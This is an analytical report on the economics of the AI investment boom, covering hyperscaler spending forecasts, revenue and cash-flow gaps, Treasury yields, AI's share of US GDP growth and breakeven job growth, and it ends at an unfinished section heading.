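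In its earlier report, Bain found that even if American companies moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI, a large gap would remain. The $6 trillion would have to come partly from businesses that barely exist yet, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*. The research firm Gartner forecasts that spending on AI data centres will far exceed AI revenue through 2030, as Cooter (2026) reports in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*. If Gartner is right, revenue will be less than half of what the example requires.

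### Why spending forecasts differ

Forecasts of AI spending in 2027 range from about $1 trillion to $1.75 trillion, partly because they cover different companies and different kinds of spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter, adds up company filings and its own estimates for five hyperscalers. Morgan Stanley also counts smaller AI cloud companies and leases, according to Lichtenberg's *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion* (2026). The research firm TrendForce includes four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The highest figure comes from UBS's chief economist, Arend Kapteyn, according to a Chinese-language report by 中金在线, *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天 云厂商明年资本开支达1.75万亿美元* (2026).

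| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | A handful of hyperscalers | $800 billion | $1 trillion or more |
| Wachter and Wachter | Five US hyperscalers | $755 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| TrendForce | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | More than $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | Hyperscalers, AI cloud companies and leases | $980 billion | $1.58 trillion |
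| UBS | Hyperscalers | not given | $1.75 trillion |

Leases account for $195 billion of Morgan Stanley's 2027 figure. A company that leases a data centre commits to years of payments, much as if it had borrowed to buy the building, but the lease doesn't appear as capital expenditure in its cash flow statement.

Forecasts of AI spending have usually been too low. According to AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026), AI companies raised their spending plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026. Kapteyn warns that public opposition to data centres could delay some of the spending, and that a fall in share prices could change his forecast considerably.

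The higher spending in these forecasts, which optimists often cite, also raises the revenue that companies need. Some of the increase doesn't buy more computing power. Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to about $220 billion, and its finance chief attributed most of the increase to more expensive memory chips. Amazon must therefore earn more from the data centres it had already planned to build.

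### Chip sales and income from users

On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. About 93% came from data centres. At that pace Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre products a year, more than three and a half times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI, whether or not anyone later pays to use the chips. The chips last for several years, so users have more than a year to cover their cost. But Nvidia's results could look excellent until the quarter its customers stop buying, and they can't show whether users will ever pay enough.

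Chip sales can rise even if the chips sit idle for lack of power. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of the 97 gigawatts they need through 2028. The bank notes that hyperscalers can keep buying scarce chips before they have the electricity to run them, which would support Nvidia's sales for a while.

Chipmakers are also helping to finance their own sales. Nvidia and Broadcom have announced separate companies that borrow money, buy chips and lease them to AI developers that have no credit rating, according to a Wallstreetcn report on Morgan Stanley's research. The chipmakers guarantee part of the chips' value in case a developer stops paying and the chips resell for too little. The chipmakers count these sales as revenue now but keep some of the risk.

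OpenAI's results are better evidence of what users will pay, and they were disappointing this autumn. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the company ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model.

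OpenAI declined to say whether it extrapolates the $50 billion from a quarter, a month or a single day, so one strong or weak month could change the figure a lot. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. But the third quarter ended in September, and the report of stalled growth covered October and November.

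OpenAI's two flat months don't show that demand for AI has stalled. Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter, and Google's latest model has been winning users, so OpenAI may be losing customers to them. If so, the industry's total revenue could still grow as Redwood requires, but strong competition would make it hard for any developer to keep prices high.

Cloud companies report stronger growth. *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI business had passed $37 billion of annualised revenue and that Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 28% in the first quarter. *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Alphabet's cloud revenue rose by 82% in the second quarter and that customers of the four largest hyperscalers had committed to spend about $2.3 trillion.

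These commitments are worth only what customers can pay. Wachter and Wachter base their forecast of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini reports that OpenAI has about $130 billion and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. At this pace, its money would last slightly less than three years. Some of what OpenAI pays cloud companies therefore comes from its investors, and those payments will continue only if revenue from users catches up with OpenAI's spending or investors provide more money.

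Morgan Stanley is much more confident that the spending will pay off. It expects new computing capacity to earn 25% to 50% a year on the capital invested. 张 reports in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元* that the bank expects renting out AI chips to leave an operating profit of 60% to 70% of the added revenue. Operating profit is normally what remains after running costs and the yearly write-off of equipment, so a 65% margin leaves 35 cents of each dollar of revenue to cover both. If $1 trillion of equipment loses $200 billion of value a year, it would have to bring in more than $570 billion a year to earn that margin, compared with $440 billion in the payback example.

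Such high returns are possible while computing power is scarce, but they would probably shrink once the hyperscalers had built enough of it. They also measure only the profit of the company that leases out the equipment. If the AI developer renting it loses money, a profitable lease does not show that users are paying for the equipment.

### When spending exceeds cash flow

For years, hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. That cash is still growing, but spending is growing faster. Murugaboopathy and Dogra found that analysts expected five hyperscalers to generate about $340 billion more operating cash in 2027 than in 2025 and to spend $534 billion more, or about $1.57 of extra spending for each extra dollar of cash.

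Capital Economics expected the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to turn negative in 2027, but it may do so sooner. 中财网 cites analysts' forecasts for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta of minus $64 billion in 2026, minus $144 billion in 2027 and minus $186 billion in 2028, compared with $180 billion in 2025. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Arete Research expects spending to take nearly all of the companies' operating cash this year and projects a gap of $600 billion.

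Some companies already spend more cash than their operations generate. Amazon's and Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter and Meta's in the third (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*; Wallstreetcn). Oracle is in the weakest position. It spent $55.7 billion in the financial year that ended in May, while its operations generated $32 billion.

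Companies can also make free cash flow look better without spending less. Microsoft recently lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, which changed the accounting category of many of its leases. According to Morgan Stanley, as reported by Wallstreetcn, the change lowers Microsoft's stated capital expenditure but leaves its real obligations the same.

Negative free cash flow does not mean that these companies are about to run out of money. Meta, for example, still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. The analysts whom 中财网 cites see the borrowing as temporary, and think free cash flow could far exceed its earlier highs once all the new data centres are in use. But investors have more say in how long the building continues when a company must persuade them every year to lend or buy shares than when it spends its own cash and can ignore sceptics.

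That dependence has grown quickly. Hyperscalers sold about $255 billion of unsecured bonds in roughly the first nine and a half months of 2026, by Morgan Stanley's count. Alphabet cut its share buybacks from more than $60 billion a year to nothing. AllianceBernstein thinks the companies' own cash may not cover their spending after 2027, and warns that this spending could fall abruptly if investors collectively decide they have lent enough.

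### Treasury yields above 5%

Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, thought this outside money would become a problem if bond yields rose too high. In a September article in the Financial Times, which Ma summarised, he warned that the AI bubble could pop if the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds "decisively breaches" 5%, the top of its range since the dotcom era.

Other borrowers pay higher interest than the US government, so a higher Treasury yield also raises hyperscalers' borrowing costs. Sharma expects them to sell fewer bonds and to find it harder to sell shares, because yields above 5% have historically hurt share prices. He also points out that such a yield would approach the economy's growth rate before adjusting for inflation. Government debt would then become harder to sustain, and the government would compete with AI companies for lenders' money.

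Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that the yield stood at 5.08% on 3 December and fell to 5.02% the next day after a weak jobs report. It had crossed Sharma's line only slightly. Anthropic's shares set a record on 3 December, when the yield was higher, and AI shares fell sharply on 4 December, while it was falling. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) connected that fall to doubts, made worse by the report on OpenAI, about whether AI can earn enough to justify the investment. Nvidia had other problems that week, including a Senate hearing about chips that ended up in China. Two days of trading can't settle Sharma's claim, but news about revenue seems to have mattered more than yields on those days.

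Some on Wall Street reply that yields are only returning to normal after central banks held them down for years. Sharma answers that the United States now owes more than a year's economic output, so the same yield does more harm than it once did. In September, Ed Yardeni, a veteran market strategist who is usually optimistic, cut the odds of his "Roaring 2020s" scenario from 80% to 70% because of the danger.

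The payback example suggests that higher yields would only slightly raise the revenue needed to pay for the investment. If investors wanted 11% a year instead of 10%, the revenue needed from $1 trillion of equipment would rise from $440 billion to about $451 billion. The rise is small because chips wear out so quickly that recovering their price adds far more to the revenue needed than the return does. Higher yields would do more damage by lowering share prices, or if lenders refused to lend at all.

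Some borrowers would suffer more than others. Morgan Stanley measured interest cover, the number of times a company's earnings could pay its interest bill. The combined earnings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could pay their interest about 31 times, or about 12 times if they borrowed another $400 billion in 2027. For Oracle and SpaceX, borrowing another $120 billion would cut the figure from about four to 1.8. 张 adds that smaller AI cloud companies are the most sensitive to borrowing costs. Sharma's warning is therefore most convincing for the weaker borrowers, though the stronger ones account for most of the spending.

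### What the spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter assumed that the companies are investing sensibly and worked out how productive AI would have to be to justify the investment.

They start with 2022, when the five hyperscalers spent $155 billion. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that spending just replaced it, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity, so if productivity multiplies by m, the companies want $620 billion × m. The authors put total spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion and split it into three parts:

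2,452 = 155 + 620 × (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

The first part pays for replacing worn-out equipment in the first year, the second pays for the expansion, and the third pays for replacing equipment in the larger stock over the next three years. Solving the equation gives m ≈ 2.7, so AI-related productivity has to rise about 2.7-fold. The return investors require, assumed to be 15% a year, cancels out of the calculation. Equipment life has some effect, since m is about 2.5 with a five-year life and about 3.0 with a three-year life.

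The Wachter and Wachter estimate is closer to Redwood's in dollars than the multiples suggest. Wachter and Wachter apply their multiple to the sector's entire output, which they put at about $870 billion before the boom, so output would rise by nearly $1.5 trillion. A tenfold rise from $118 billion, as in Redwood's estimate, would add about $1.1 trillion. The dates differ, and output is not the same as revenue, but by both calculations, annual business would have to grow by more than $1 trillion.

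The paper also estimates what AI could add to the US economy by 2030. With no further jump in productivity, GDP would be about 5% larger than without AI. One more jump of the same size would make it 20% larger, and two would make it 58% larger. The paper assumes a 50% chance of a jump in 2029 and again in 2030, because those odds express the greatest uncertainty. They don't come from the spending data, so the larger growth figures are much more speculative than the 2.7 figure.

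Even the 2.7 reflects only what managers apparently believe, and the paper acknowledges that they may be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers would pay for. Companies can also overbuild without misjudging the technology, if each expects to win most of the same market. To check this, the paper repeats the calculation as if each company expected to be the sole survivor. The required rise in productivity then ranges from twofold at Amazon to sixfold at Oracle. The calculation shows how much the hyperscalers have staked on AI, but it isn't evidence against a bubble, because it assumes that the investment is not a mistake.

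Customers may get much of the benefit even if AI proves as productive as the companies hope. When developers compete hard and prices fall, a business that uses AI can gain a lot while the owner of the data centre barely recovers its costs. In *How to think about AI investment*, Capital Economics doubts that individual companies' earnings will justify their spending, but expects the wider use of AI to make the investment worthwhile for the economy as a whole.

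## How much US growth depends on AI spending

The US economy grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 than Fortune's article suggested. Lichtenberg used the government's first estimate, an annual rate of 3.4%. On 25 November, nine days after the article appeared, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) raised the estimate to 4.3%. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. Output rose by 1.1% in the quarter itself, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026).

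Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, credited the revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which the AI build-out and software had lifted. But IANS reports that software accounted for much of the change in investment, and that the change came mainly from revised price data. If software prices rose less than statisticians had thought, the same dollars bought more software, so growth after inflation goes up even though no one spent more. The revision is therefore weak evidence that the AI boom was bigger than Fortune supposed.

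The new figure may be revised again. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* that the BEA will publish a third estimate on 23 December and that President Trump has called for an investigation of the second, alleging that the change was deliberate. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an early estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

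Goldman Sachs estimates that AI drove more than half of the growth in business investment in the first three quarters. That is a share of investment growth, not of all economic growth, and business investment is a much smaller part of GDP than household spending. AI's share is high partly because companies have invested little in other things. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reported figures from Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics for the last quarter of 2025. Investment in computers and communications equipment was up 61%, while investment in other equipment fell 17%.

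### Why an imported server adds nothing to GDP

The BEA measures what the country produces by adding up what buyers spend and taking out what came from abroad:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a hyperscaler buys a $100 server from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP doesn't change. Imports are subtracted because the investment figure includes foreign products, not because buying them makes America poorer. The result is different if American workers do some of the work, or if statisticians miss part of the purchase.

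| Purchase | Investment | Imports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported server, $100 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Server assembled in the US from $70 of imported parts | +100 | −70 | +30 |
| US construction work on a data centre, $100 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Imported server, with $40 of chips missing from the investment figures | +60 | −100 | −40 |

Something like the first row happened on a large scale in early 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Economic Update* (2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 10.6% in the first quarter as AI spending surged. Imports also rose, and trade took 0.37 percentage points off growth, which was only 2.1%.

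The last row illustrates Goldman's other point, that the investment statistics undercount chips. Whatever value they miss is also missing from GDP, wherever the chips were made. Goldman estimates that AI investment will add 0.6 percentage points to US growth in 2027 if chips are included, but only 0.2 points without them, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Lichtenberg calls the larger figure "true" growth. The missing chips should account for the 0.4-point gap, because imports don't belong in GDP even when it is measured perfectly. Imports help explain why even the "true" figure is so small.

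Goldman expects AI spending to rise from just over $900 billion a year at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion, or nearly 4% of the economy, at the end of 2027. The increase equals about 1.4% of GDP, but it would add 0.6 points to "true" growth and 0.2 to the official figure. This comparison is rough because the dollar amounts include price rises and the growth figures don't. Excluding the undercounted chips, AI accounts for 4.3 points of the 8% growth Goldman expects in business investment, but only about a twelfth of the 2.4% growth it expects in GDP.

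These sums cover only buying the equipment. A server that adds nothing to GDP when it arrives can still add to it for years afterwards if American companies sell services that run on it.

### Why the estimates differ

Economists' estimates of AI's contribution to growth range from a fifth of a percentage point to well over one.

| Forecaster | Period | Percentage points added to US growth |
|---|---|---|
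| Goldman Sachs, official GDP | 2027 | 0.2 |
| Capital Economics | 2025 | 0.3 |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, "true" GDP | 2027 | 0.6 |
| Morgan Stanley | 2027 | 0.9 |
| AllianceBernstein | 2026 | 1.5 |

The two estimates for 2025 agree. Growth averaged 2.5% in the period Pantheon studied, so AI supplied about an eighth of it.

Goldman and Morgan Stanley disagree mostly about how much of each extra dollar of AI spending adds to American GDP. Their forecasts for the rise in spending in 2027 are similar, at $500 billion for Goldman and about $600 billion for Morgan Stanley. Morgan Stanley's increase equals about 1.7% of GDP, so its estimated contribution of 0.9 points to growth implies that roughly half of the increase counts toward GDP. The share is only about a seventh in Goldman's official measure, but over 40% in its "true" measure. Morgan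 Stanley's 0.9 is probably closer in kind to the "true" figure and isn't directly comparable with Goldman's official 0.2.

AllianceBernstein's figure is larger because it counts all private investment in computers, information-processing equipment and software. That investment is about 8% of GDP and includes plenty of software unrelated to AI. The 1.5 points are also an assumption the firm uses for illustration. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said AI had supplied 65% of GDP growth so far in 2026, according to a 财联社 report of 20 November. That would be about 1.7 points, based on the growth figures published by then. Sløk may not have subtracted imported equipment, since doing so makes it hard to reach such a large estimate.

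Even a good estimate can mislead, because growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. If hyperscalers spent $1 trillion in both 2027 and 2028, their spending would add nothing to growth in 2028. AllianceBernstein therefore expects AI's contribution to growth to roughly halve between 2026 and 2030, although it expects spending to double.

AI spending also displaces other spending, which these estimates may not account for. Jessica Rindels and David Mericle of Goldman Sachs found that data centres crowd out other construction and raise companies' borrowing costs, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Companies that pay for AI services also cut back on other technology. If the boom ended, some of the displaced spending could return.

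### What the end of the boom would cost

According to Ma, Redwood estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and expects growth to fall by about that much as the investment slows. If spending then falls by 10% in 2028, as she forecasts, GDP would be about 0.1% lower.

The 0.1% seems small for a cut of about $100 billion, which is nearly 0.3% of GDP, but it makes sense if about two-thirds of the money would have gone on imports or on data centres abroad. The column in The Star estimated that a 5% fall in technology investment would reduce growth by up to one percentage point. Even on AllianceBernstein's broad measure, a 5% fall would be worth only 0.4% of GDP before subtracting imports, so the rest would have to come from its effects on the wider economy.

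Redwood expects a fall in share prices to do more damage than a fall in the investment itself. When shares rise, their owners feel richer and spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. She estimates that the past year's rally raised GDP by around 0.4% and that a sell-off would do a similar amount of harm.

Capital Economics forecast a 12% fall in the S&P 500 from its early November level, which would erase about $8.6 trillion of wealth in a market worth about $72 trillion. Redwood's estimated loss of 0.4% of GDP is about $140 billion, which implies that shareholders would cut their spending by less than two cents for each dollar they lost. If they cut it by three cents, the loss would be over 0.7% of GDP. The loss would also be greater if the market fell further. Klement's forecast of 5,000 for the S&P 500 implies a drop almost three times as large, which on Redwood's assumptions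 would reduce GDP by a little over 1%.

Consumer spending may depend on share prices more than usual. Allen told Edwards that much of its strength comes from wealthier people who have gained from shares, often technology shares. Michael Gapen, Morgan Stanley's chief US economist, similarly thinks that AI money is mostly supporting upper-income households, according to Lichtenberg. A fall in AI shares would affect these households first.

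The largest losses would be in Asia. Redwood expects growth in 2027 to be about three percentage points lower in Taiwan and one point lower in South Korea, with a further drag in 2028. Taiwan's loss would be ten times the US loss, and would come while AI spending was still rising, but more slowly. Taiwan would lose more because the $100 that the BEA subtracts as an import in the server example is an export that adds to Taiwan's GDP, and Taiwan's economy is far smaller.

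### The test of 2001

Redwood claims that a fall in capital spending has generally not been enough to cause a recession, but she acknowledges that the dotcom bust is an awkward precedent. The US economy was in recession from March to November 2001, after companies cut their spending on computers and telecommunications equipment.

The timing of the 2001 recession gives her some support, though. Business investment kept falling in 2002, yet the economy grew that year. If falling investment were enough to cause a recession, this one should have lasted longer. Falling investment was also only one of several causes, as share prices had been dropping since early 2000 and the attacks of September 2001 came when the economy was already weak. Her claim is probably right, but it describes a milder event than her forecast, which also includes falling share prices and possibly tighter credit.

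Shearing noted that American factories make less of the equipment than they did in 2001, so foreign ones would bear more of the loss. But the Federal Reserve might find it harder to cut interest rates as much as it did that year, when it lowered its rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. Inflation on its preferred measure was 3.8% in October 2026, well above its 2% target, according to Brown. 财联社's *美银2027年展望* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects three more rate rises, though it thinks the Federal Reserve could start cutting if AI spending slowed sharply.

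### Kelly's forecast and the banks'

Kelly's forecast of 1.6% growth may not measure the same thing as Goldman's 2.4% and Morgan Stanley's 2.5%. Kelly's figure covers the next four quarters, while the banks' figures are for 2027, and forecasters often calculate yearly growth by comparing average output in one year with the average in the year before.

The difference between the two measures matters after a strong second half. With growth at annual rates of 2.1%, 2.2%, 4.3% and 2.9% in the four quarters of 2026, output ends the year well above its average for the year. If it then grew by only 1.6% during 2027, average output in 2027 would still be about 2.2% higher than in 2026. Most of the banks' disagreement with Kelly would therefore disappear if they compared yearly averages, but it would remain if they measured growth from the end of one year to the end of the next, as some forecasters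 do.

Any remaining gap comes mainly from different views on productivity, because Kelly and Morgan Stanley have similar views on hiring. Output growth roughly equals growth in the number of workers plus growth in output per worker. Adding 50,000 jobs a month to a total of some 160 million raises employment by about 0.4% a year. Output per worker would then have to rise by about 1.2% a year for the economy to grow 1.6%, and by about 2.1% for it to grow 2.5%.

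In *Economy*, his section of the firm's outlook for the coming year, Kelly (2026) describes "a path of moderation". He blames weak hiring on a shortage of workers, which would also hold back growth with or without an AI boom. AI could affect his forecast through output per worker, but his 1.6% forecast doesn't require AI investment to collapse.

It is also unclear how much AI will raise productivity. AllianceBernstein cites a review of studies whose estimates range from zero to 3.5% a year and average around 1%, the same as Redwood's estimate.

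### Whether growth would go with the boom

Most banks expect US economic growth to slow in 2027, partly because AI investment is no longer growing as fast as it was. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley forecast growth of between 1.9% and 2.5%, compared with 2.6% in 2026, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). Michael Feroli, JPMorgan's chief US economist, compares the economy to an aircraft flying on one engine, but he expects the slowdown in AI spending to be mild and cheaper petrol to partly offset it.

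Bank of America expects US GDP growth to slip only from 2.3% in 2027 to 2.1% in 2028, even as growth in business investment drops from 7.0% to 2.9%, 财联社 reports. The forecast doesn't include an outright fall in investment, mainly because the bank couldn't tell when one might come. The bank thinks a collapse would hurt shares, consumer spending and jobs together and make a recession more likely.

Barclays strategists said the economy's other supports are "irrelevant" if the AI trade really is unwinding, according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds, other pillars holding up the U.S. economy* (2026). Their 2027 target of 8,700 for the S&P 500 suggests they don't think an unwinding is very likely.

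A rough calculation shows what it would take for growth to fall to zero, starting from the 2.6% expected for 2026 and assuming that all the losses occur in one year. The first column uses Redwood's estimates. The second replaces her 0.3 points with Morgan Stanley's 0.9, and increases the loss from a 10% cut because more of each dollar would count towards GDP. The third adds Klement's much larger fall in share prices.

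| Percentage points | Redwood | With Morgan Stanley's 0.9 | With Klement's fall in shares too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2026 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| AI spending stops adding to growth | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Rising shares stop adding to growth | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| AI spending falls by 10% | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shares fall | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Growth left | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The table leaves out rate cuts, which would help, and a credit squeeze or mass layoffs, which could turn weak growth into a recession. It is also harsher than Redwood's own forecast, which spreads the losses over two years.

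Fortune's fear is therefore reasonable as a warning about slower growth, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that growth would end with the AI boom. On Redwood's figures, more than half of growth would remain even in a bad year. Growth would disappear only if AI mattered as much as Morgan Stanley believes and share prices fell about as far as Klement predicts. Even then, the fall in share prices would reduce growth more than the cut in AI spending would.

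## Why hiring fell to about 50,000 a month

American employers added an average of 48,000 jobs a month in the 12 months to September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Bureau first reported a gain of 165,000 for October, then revised it to 144,000. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1% to 4.0%.

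These figures are the small difference between the number of people who start jobs each month and the number who leave them. In September, employers hired more than five million people, equal to 3.4% of all employees, and nearly as many people left a job.

One unusual month also pulled down the 48,000 average. Payrolls fell by 140,000 in October 2025 as tens of thousands of government employees who had accepted buyouts left the payroll, according to Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the jobs site Indeed. After later revisions, the other 11 months averaged about 60,000. The average for the 12 months to October 2026 rose to 67,000, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026), partly because it no longer included October 2025. The average for September to November was 47,000, so "about 50,000" is still a fair description.

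### Why one month settles little

The Bureau surveys about 119,000 businesses and government agencies each month. Some reply late, so it revises each month's estimate of jobs added twice, and once a year it checks the total number of jobs against nearly complete tax records. The estimate for September 2026 began at 29,000, rose to 60,000 and then fell to 3,000. The latest annual check, still preliminary, lowered the number of jobs in March 2026 by 79,000. Spread over the previous year, that would lower average monthly job growth by nearly 7,000.

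Even a final figure has sampling error, because the survey doesn't cover every employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) publishes 90% confidence intervals, which should contain the true change about nine times in ten. The table shows the bureau's first estimates for periods ending in September, along with each margin of error and that margin divided by the number of months.

| Period | Change in jobs | Margin of error | Margin per month |
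|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 29,000 | ±122,000 | ±122,000 |
| 3 months | 152,000 | ±169,000 | ±56,000 |
| 6 months | 394,000 | ±215,000 | ±36,000 |
| 12 months | 496,000 | ±281,000 | ±23,000 |

With a margin of error of 122,000, November's estimated loss of 6,000 jobs could have been anything from a loss of 128,000 to a gain of 116,000. The yearly average is much more reliable, but if the estimate is 48,000 a month, the true figure could still easily be 30,000 or 70,000.

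The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households. The margin of error for a monthly change is roughly 0.3 percentage points, so November's drop of 0.1 points could be sampling error. The fall from 4.5% a year earlier is better evidence that unemployment has come down.

### How many jobs the economy needs

Breakeven hiring depends mostly on how fast the labour force grows. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The Chicago Fed, one of the regional banks of the Federal Reserve, starts its calculation with the working-age population and the long-run share of it that is willing and able to work. A simplified version is:

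breakeven hiring = monthly growth in the labour force × (1 − unemployment rate) × (payroll jobs ÷ people employed)

The last term converts people into payroll jobs, since payrolls leave out many of the self-employed but count someone with two jobs twice.

In October 2026 the labour force was 170.7 million, the unemployment rate was 4.1%, and there were about 98 payroll jobs for every 100 people employed. If the labour force grew by 0.4% a year, about 57,000 people would join it each month. Some 55,000 of them would have to find work to keep the unemployment rate at 4.1%, which would take about 53,000 payroll jobs. The same calculation gives very different answers at other growth rates:

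| Yearly growth in the labour force | Breakeven hiring per month |
|---|---|
| 2% | 267,000 |
| 1% | 134,000 |
| 0.4% | 53,000 |
| 0% | 0 |
| −0.1% | −13,000 |

Morgan Stanley's estimate of about 50,000 therefore implies that the labour force is growing by a little under 0.4% a year. Two Federal Reserve economists, Murray and Vidangos (2026), wrote in April in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* that this growth could be near zero from this year, because net immigration was low and the population was ageing. Payrolls would then be almost as likely to fall as to rise in any given month. According to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026), they thought payrolls could fall by as much as 100,000 in one or more months of 2026 without anything unusual having happened.

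Unemployment can fall even when hiring is weak, as it did in November. The number of people with jobs rose by only 22,000 in the household survey, but the labour force shrank by 178,000, as Ariane Curtis of Capital Economics pointed out in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The number of unemployed people therefore fell by 200,000.

Estimates of breakeven hiring still vary widely. The economist Justin Wolfers collected several of the estimates below in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (2026), and Lichtenberg reported others.

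| Estimate | Jobs per month |
|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed | 77,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | about 50,000 |
| Oxford Economics, August 2026 | about 50,000, falling to zero in 2027 |
| Bank of America | about 20,000 |
| Brookings Institution and American Enterprise Institute | 20,000 |
| Murray and Vidangos | 5,000 |
| Dallas Fed, August to December 2025 | −3,000 |

The past year fits the lower estimates better. Payrolls grew by roughly 800,000, while the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. If the economy had needed 50,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, employers would have created only about 200,000 more than that, far too few to explain a fall of 900,000. This is a rough check because the two counts come from different surveys. It also can't show whether people left the labour force because they retired, moved abroad or gave up looking for work.

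Some economists prefer a tougher standard, since a low breakeven figure can make the job market look healthy when people have stopped looking for work because nobody would hire them. In *2026 U.S. Job Growth Has Lagged Far Behind Optimal Levels*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, Weller (2026) calculated that the economy needs to add about 97,000 jobs a month to keep the employed share of the population from falling. That target is too high for judging unemployment, because employers would have to make up for every retirement to meet it.

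Migration adds to the uncertainty because nobody measures it well. The Bureau's count of people aged 16 and over was still growing by about 130,000 a month between June and October, while Wolfers cites projections that the whole US population may shrink this year. Both could be true, since the Bureau's count leaves out children. But the Bureau updates its population estimates only once a year, so its count may be out of date.

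### Kelly's missing jobs

Kelly started from economic growth instead. He reasoned that two years of growth at 2.3% should have brought about 155,000 jobs a month, but employers added 48,000, Lichtenberg reported. That leaves a gap of about 107,000 a month to explain.

Kelly's calculation depends on how fast output per worker grows. Adding 155,000 jobs a month to a total of about 160 million raises employment by nearly 1.2% a year, so output per worker would have to rise by only 1.1% for total output to grow by 2.3%. At 48,000 jobs a month, it would have to rise by about 1.9%.

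Kelly blames the shortage of workers mainly on the drop in immigration, which has been very large. Researchers at the Dallas Fed estimate that 548,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country than entered it in 2025, Axios reports. They also estimate that breakeven hiring fell from a peak of about 250,000 a month in 2023 to about 10,000 by July 2025. Ageing has slowed labour force growth for decades, but it can't explain such a sudden drop. Foreign-born workers made up about 19% of the labour force in October 2026.

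Employment among people aged 25 to 54 also supports Kelly's view. Few people of that age are students or retired, so a shortage of jobs should clearly lower the share who are employed. But 80.7% of them had jobs in March 2026, the same as the 2024 average, according to Employ America's *estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey*.

His explanation is incomplete. A shortage of workers explains why employers added few jobs, but not why output still grew by 2.3%. If output per worker had risen by only 1.1% a year, growth would have been about 1.5%. Output per worker therefore grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than that, and AI is one possible cause. Wolfers also argues that lower immigration reduces both the number of jobs the economy needs and the number it creates, because immigrants' spending creates work for others.

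### Whether AI is replacing workers

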